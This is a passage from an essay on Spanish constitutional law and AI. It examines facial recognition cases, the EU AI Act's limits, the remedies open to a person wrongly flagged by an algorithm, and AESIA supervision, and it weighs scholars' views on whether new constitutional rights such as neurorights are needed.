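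The Strasbourg court found breaches of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It considered facial recognition highly intrusive and required the strongest justification for its live use. A peaceful protester's minor offence could not meet that standard. Ridaura Martínez cites the judgment for recognising a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful protest because they expect surveillance. This is close to Presno Linera's first danger, and the case provides a concrete example, which his article lacks. The Court required detailed rules and strong safeguards but did not prohibit the technology, so the judgment supports strict limits more clearly than a complete ban.

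The AI Act would forbid the live search in a case like Glukhin's, because failing to announce a demonstration is not an annex II offence. Identifying someone from pictures on Telegram would fall under the weaker rules for searches after the event. The Act offers even less protection against systems that forecast where a protest will happen, because its ban on predicting crime covers only the risk that a particular person will offend.

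A ban on identification also does not cover cameras that analyse people without naming them. In *Tratamientos biométricos no identificantes mediante inteligencia artificial*, Escajedo San-Epifanio studies systems that analyse faces, voices or posture to estimate a person's state and probable reactions. She argues that some of these systems may threaten rights at least as much as identification does. Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition by police, but the final ban covers only workplaces and schools. According to the Commission's guidelines, that ban does not cover systems that measure a crowd's overall stress without inferring the emotions of identifiable people.

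### Wrong identification and the right not to be identified

In his discussion of discrimination, Presno Linera reports two objections to facial recognition from the Parliament's resolution of 6 October 2021 on AI in criminal law. The first is that many systems misidentify people, disproportionately ethnic minorities, LGBTI people, children, older people and women. The second is that people have a right to be identified correctly and a right not to be identified at all, unless the law requires it for compelling and legitimate public interest reasons.

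Even a small error rate matters when a system searches a crowd. The following figures are invented for illustration:

- Faces scanned, none of them on the police list: 100,000
- False-match rate, the share of these people whom the system wrongly matches with someone on the list: 0.1%
- False alerts: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100

If ten wanted people also walked past and the system recognised them all, the police would receive 110 alerts, of which only about 9% would be correct. An overall rate can also hide discrimination. If half of the 100 false alerts concerned a minority that made up a tenth of the crowd, each member of that minority would be nine times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly stopped.

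Ridaura Martínez says that most of the people wrongly arrested because of facial recognition have been Black or women, often after officers failed to check the match. The AI Act addresses this problem by requiring, in principle, that two qualified people verify a match, and by barring the police from taking decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Software with a lower false-match rate would also help.

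The system would still have scanned 100,000 people, and the second objection would be as strong as before. A perfectly accurate system would be more dangerous to anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as a journalist's source or a person visiting a clinic.

A British case involved both problems. South Wales Police scanned crowds at public events, compared the faces with a list of wanted people and immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. In 2019 the High Court accepted that this interfered with the private life of those scanned but found it lawful and saw no proof of discrimination. Jiménez López and colleagues argue that the AI Act would not allow the same practice today. The Court of Appeal had already reversed the High Court's decision in August 2020. It held that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. It also held that the rules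 left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, a defect that testing the software would not have fixed.

Presno Linera does not develop the right not to be identified or say where in the Constitution it belongs. A court could not apply this right based on a non-binding resolution, but the right follows fairly easily from his own argument. If data protection gives people power over their data, and a face becomes data when a camera turns it into a template, then scanning someone without a legal basis already takes that power away. This argument supports his ban better than the error rate does, because engineers may keep reducing the error rate.

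### The security case for the exceptions

Compelling public interests override the right in Parliament's resolution, and some of the interests behind the exceptions are clearly compelling. If someone has abducted a child and may be taking her through a railway station, finding her face in the recordings the next day may be too late. The harm to other passengers is real but limited if the search covers a few stations for a few hours and the police delete everything else.

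Supporters also point to results. Ridaura Martínez reports that Interpol's facial recognition system has helped identify nearly 1,500 terrorists, criminals, fugitives and missing people since late 2016, and that in Ukraine the technology has helped identify the dead and reunite families. Jiménez López and colleagues compare it with fingerprints and DNA, which have solved old cases, and add that it can stop officers from following the wrong person. These are good reasons to let police use facial recognition under clear rules, but most of them concern comparisons with existing records. Interpol's system, for example, checks images that member countries send and does not scan crowds, so its figures are little help in judging how much live surveillance would add.

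The European Data Protection Board is more sceptical. In its guidelines, it says that remote identification in public places often poses an unacceptable risk in a democratic society, and recommends a general ban as the starting point. It also warns against treating facial recognition as a miracle solution.

The case for live searches is strongest for the first two exceptions, where a life may depend on the next few hours. It is weaker for suspects, because the police can often find them by other means and a delay need not endanger anyone. Cotino Hueso points out that each member state may decide whether to allow the exceptions and may set stricter conditions than the Act does. Spain could therefore permit live searches for victims and imminent threats, but not for suspects who pose no immediate danger.

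## Who must protect these rights and how a person can enforce them

Spain would have to make that choice by statute. Presno Linera wants binding law to govern AI far more widely, and he calls this the main challenge AI poses for the rule of law.

### Law and ethics

In 2018 an EU advisory group on ethics asked who is responsible when an autonomous system produces unwanted results, and how to keep machine learning from manipulating people for commercial or political ends. Presno Linera repeats these questions and argues that they need legal answers. A person with a complaint can ask a court to enforce a statute, but not an ethical guideline.

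Presno Linera compares two charters from 2021. The Spanish government completed its Charter of Digital Rights on 14 July. According to its introduction, the charter does not create legal rules. It describes new problems and suggests principles and policies. Portugal's parliament passed its charter as a statute, Law 27/2021 of 17 May. The statute has rules on algorithmic decisions and also protects people against the unlawful collection of their location when they make a call.

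The contrast is fair, but legal force achieves less than it might seem to. Even the Portuguese right to appeal against algorithmic decisions applies on the terms "provided by law", so people may still need further legislation to use it. Spain has had a similar disappointment with Organic Law 3/2018, which lists digital rights, including privacy when employees use work devices or their employer tracks their location. In *Encuesta*, the separately published text of his survey answers, Cotino Hueso (2025) complains that these rights have neither constitutional rank nor enough detail to make a tangible difference.

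Presno Linera (2025) observes in *Il Regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale* that pressure from technology companies affected the negotiations on the AI Act. In the survey by Aba and colleagues, he counts 356 uses of the word "market" in the Act and 96 references to fundamental rights, 51 of them in the preamble. The count is weak evidence, since any product regulation mentions the market often. His better evidence is that the Act lets companies export systems whose use it bans inside the EU.

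### When Spain needs an organic law

Presno Linera thinks Spain needs an organic law, a statute that requires an absolute majority in Congress, when the use of AI affects who holds a fundamental right, the basic powers that make it up, its essential guarantees against public authorities, or its limits. A law allowing police to use facial recognition to search crowds would need to be organic, but a rule on the file format of a ministry's records would not. The Constitutional Court reads the requirement narrowly, so an ordinary statute can regulate many details of how people exercise a right.

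In 2022 he listed matters on which Spain still lacked proper legal rules. These are the ones closest to privacy and data protection:

- transparency of algorithms, with clear access to the personal data they use and an easy way to transfer it;
- effective protection against bias and discrimination;
- the use of AI by police and courts, and surveillance through remote biometric identification;
- the duties and liability of those who develop or deploy AI;
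- appeals against decisions taken by AI systems;
- a national supervisory authority.

The list slightly overstates the gap, because the GDPR already gave people rights to see and transfer much of their data. The AI Act has since added duties for developers and users of high-risk systems, and Spain has created a supervisor, but appeals have changed less.

### Public bodies, contractors and private firms

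Article 9.1 of the Constitution binds both citizens and public authorities. For Presno Linera, the authorities include parliament, government, courts, regional and local bodies, and EU institutions when they act in Spain. Companies that run a public service have the same duties as these authorities, but only when they exercise public powers. For example, a firm has these duties when a council authorises it to impose penalties, but not when it only manages a car park for the council.

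Most software suppliers exercise no such powers, so this rule doesn't cover them. For outsourcing, he turns to a resolution of October 2020 in which the European Parliament asked for public contracts to reflect the ethical standards that apply to authorities. It is odd to rely on ethics instead of law here. The stronger answer is that a public body remains responsible for the decisions it takes with a supplier's system, and must write its contracts so that it can inspect and correct that system.

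Private firms have duties too, but Presno Linera says the extent of those duties depends on the particular legal relationship. He says employers must inform workers in advance, which makes sense because an employee can't easily refuse a system that her manager has chosen. Since 2021, Spanish law has required companies to tell the works council about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs, though this does little for people whose workplace has no council.

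Shoppers usually have more freedom to go elsewhere, but they may not know they have a reason to. Suppose a hotel website charges one customer €90 and another €110 for the same room because its software predicts the second will pay more. Presno Linera warns that such personalised prices can hide discrimination. EU law requires online traders to disclose when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. It doesn't require them to show the price other customers received, so the second customer still cannot tell whether her postcode or nationality added €20 to her price.

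This approach is harder to apply to large technology companies. José Tudela Aranda, a legal adviser to the parliament of Aragon, points out in the survey that states know how to inspect a traditional company but cannot be sure that a multinational complies with the AI Act. Francisco Balaguer Callejón, of the University of Granada, wants regulators to address the business models that reward intrusive profiling, because penalties for individual breaches do not remove their cause.

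### One wrong flag, from complaint to amparo

In an invented case, a ministry uses an AI system to look for fraud, and the system links Elena, a student with a state grant, to the undeclared income of another woman with the same name. An official accepts the result and orders Elena to repay €3,000.

Elena can ask the ministry for her data and demand a correction. She can also complain for free to the Ombudsman, whom Presno Linera lists first among the institutions that protect rights. The Ombudsman can investigate any public administration, demand information and recommend a change, but cannot cancel the repayment order. The Ombudsman must also suspend the individual inquiry if she goes to court over the same matter.

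The Spanish Data Protection Agency has stronger powers. It can find that the ministry broke the GDPR and require it to correct the record, but it cannot fine a ministry or decide whether Elena qualifies for the grant. These limits may not matter if the correct data leave the ministry with no grounds for its order, because the ministry should then withdraw the order itself.

Under article 85 of the AI Act, Elena may complain about the system to the AI supervisor, which can examine whether the ministry and the supplier met their duties. Its examination could reveal that the software regularly confuses people with common names. The complaint would not by itself return Elena's money, so she also needs to go to court.

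Presno Linera describes two court procedures, and Elena may use both at once. The ordinary procedure deals with any illegality, for example if the ministry never gave her a chance to respond. The fast-track procedure gives priority to alleged breaches of certain fundamental rights, including all those in article 18. She would use it to argue that the ministry had violated her right to data protection by using false data and refusing to correct it.

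The deadline for the fast-track procedure is generally ten days from notice of the decision, but the ministry has a month to answer Elena's request for data. She may therefore have to allege a breach before she knows what the system got wrong. A complaint to the Ombudsman does not suspend the deadline. The ordinary procedure usually allows two months, which is more realistic for a case that depends on technical evidence.

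If the courts reject her claim, she can ask the Constitutional Court for amparo, an individual appeal for breach of certain fundamental rights. She must first exhaust the other judicial remedies and show that her case has special constitutional importance. A case about AI might meet that test, since the Court can accept cases that raise a question on which it has no doctrine. The unfairness of a wrong repayment order wouldn't be enough on its own. Amparo doesn't cover the right to a grant, so her appeal would have to concern the data.

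Presno Linera said in 2025 that Spain's judicial remedies were sufficient, though judges might need training in AI. Elena's case partly supports him, because she has several routes and a court can annul the order, but she has difficulty getting the evidence in time. In 2022 he had called for better access to the data that algorithms use. Without that access, those remedies will often fail.

His view also fits individual errors better than mass ones. If the same fault affects 4,000 students, most will probably repay or give up, and a judgment for Elena may not help the others. Cotino Hueso proposes collective protection for this reason, and likens the social damage done by algorithms to environmental damage. Tudela suggests specialised court sections and faster decisions. Lucrecio Rebollo Delgado, of Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, expects other AI systems to detect and reverse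 violations. That might help find the other 3,999 students, but someone would have to supervise the second system too.

### Supervision in 2026

Spain created its AI supervisor, AESIA, by Royal Decree 729/2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act and when no other member state had such an agency. Presno Linera considers a specialised body reasonable because AI affects many rights besides data protection. Under its statute, AESIA must reduce risks to privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental rights, and may inspect and penalise.

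Cotino Hueso objects that AESIA's legal structure does not give it enough independence for work so close to fundamental rights. The Data Protection Agency is an independent authority, whereas AESIA belongs to the ministry for digital affairs. In Elena's case, one part of the government would be checking another. Presno Linera does not address this problem in his survey answer, although in 2022 he insisted that courts must be able to review the decisions of AI supervisors.

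The government approved a draft law on the good use and governance of AI on 11 March 2025. Under the draft, the Data Protection Agency would supervise banned practices involving biometric systems and border control, separate bodies would supervise those involving justice and elections, and AESIA would cover the rest. Suarez Puga (2026), in *¿Regular Para Innovar?*, finds that the bill looks like the AI Act copied into a national statute. If so, it would do little to meet Presno Linera's demand for specific protective legislation, because the Act already applies directly in Spain. A national law adds most where the Act leaves a choice, such as whether authorities can fine public bodies.

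The Act's duties begin at different times. Hernández López (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y el límite de la privacidad*, sets out the original timetable:

- 2 February 2025: general provisions and banned practices;
- 2 August 2025: rules on supervisory authorities and general-purpose models, and most penalties;
- 2 August 2026: most other provisions, including those for high-risk uses such as biometrics and recruitment;
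- 2 August 2027: duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals would also delay the high-risk duties, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The delay would cover the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which Presno Linera regards as an important preventive safeguard. Someone in Elena's position therefore needs to check which timetable applies to the system before relying on that duty, but the GDPR and the Constitution protect her either way.

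### Does the Constitution need a new right?

Asked in the survey whether the Constitution needs a new right to deal with AI, Presno Linera answers no, "at least for now". He thinks the existing rights are worded broadly enough, although parliament must still pass new statutes. His main example is neurorights, a group of proposed rights against the misuse of technology that reads or alters brain activity. Chile added protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it to its constitution in 2021. Presno Linera finds each proposed right already covered in Spain:

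| Proposed neuroright | Where he finds it in the Spanish Constitution |
|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Privacy and data protection (article 18) |
| Personal identity | Physical and moral integrity, and freedom of ideology (articles 15 and 16) |
| Free will | Free development of personality (article 10.1), reflected in several other rights |
| Fair access to mental enhancement | Non-discrimination (article 14) |
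| Protection against bias | Non-discrimination (article 14) |

He was less firm in 2022, when he wrote that digital technology might require constitutional changes and mentioned neurorights as a case where such changes had begun.

The argument works well for mental privacy. If a headset records a person's brain signals, the recording is personal data, and article 18 clearly applies. The argument is weaker for fair access to enhancement, since a ban on discrimination does not oblige the state to provide anything. A person also cannot seek amparo directly under article 10.1, so a claim about free will would have to rely on another right.

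Cotino Hueso largely agrees and calls Chile's neurorights more noise than substance, but he concedes that the reform encouraged Chilean courts to adopt a more concrete interpretation. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator. A Spanish court could probably reach the same result under article 18, though an explicit provision makes the issue harder to overlook.

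Ana Aba Catoira also prefers to strengthen existing guarantees, and warns that a constitutional amendment could soon be out of date. Rebollo thinks the term "digital rights" mixes real fundamental rights with minor legal powers. Hernández López quotes an opposing view from the preamble to Organic Law 3/2018, which calls for raising a new generation of digital rights to constitutional rank.

Tudela is the most open to reform among the seven scholars. He thinks it is too early to amend the constitution, but would eventually add general principles on AI and a right to transparency that takes account of the digital world. He expects the easier amendment procedure to be enough if the two main parties agree. A right added that way would not have access to amparo, because it would have to join the specially protected group that includes article 18, and changing that group requires two-thirds majorities,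 an election and a referendum. Sánchez Barrilao (2026), who has written about the place of AI in the constitution since 2016, returned to the subject in June with *Constitucionalizar la inteligencia artificial*.

Mario Hernández Ramos sees no need for new substantive rights, but supports procedural ones that help people use the rights they have. He is willing to consider a right to "algorithmic due process" against companies as well as the state. Under such a right, Elena could receive the evidence behind the flag with the repayment order, before her ten days begin. Parliament could impose this rule on public bodies by statute, without amending the Constitution. The rule would fill the gap on appeals that Presno Linera identified in 2022.
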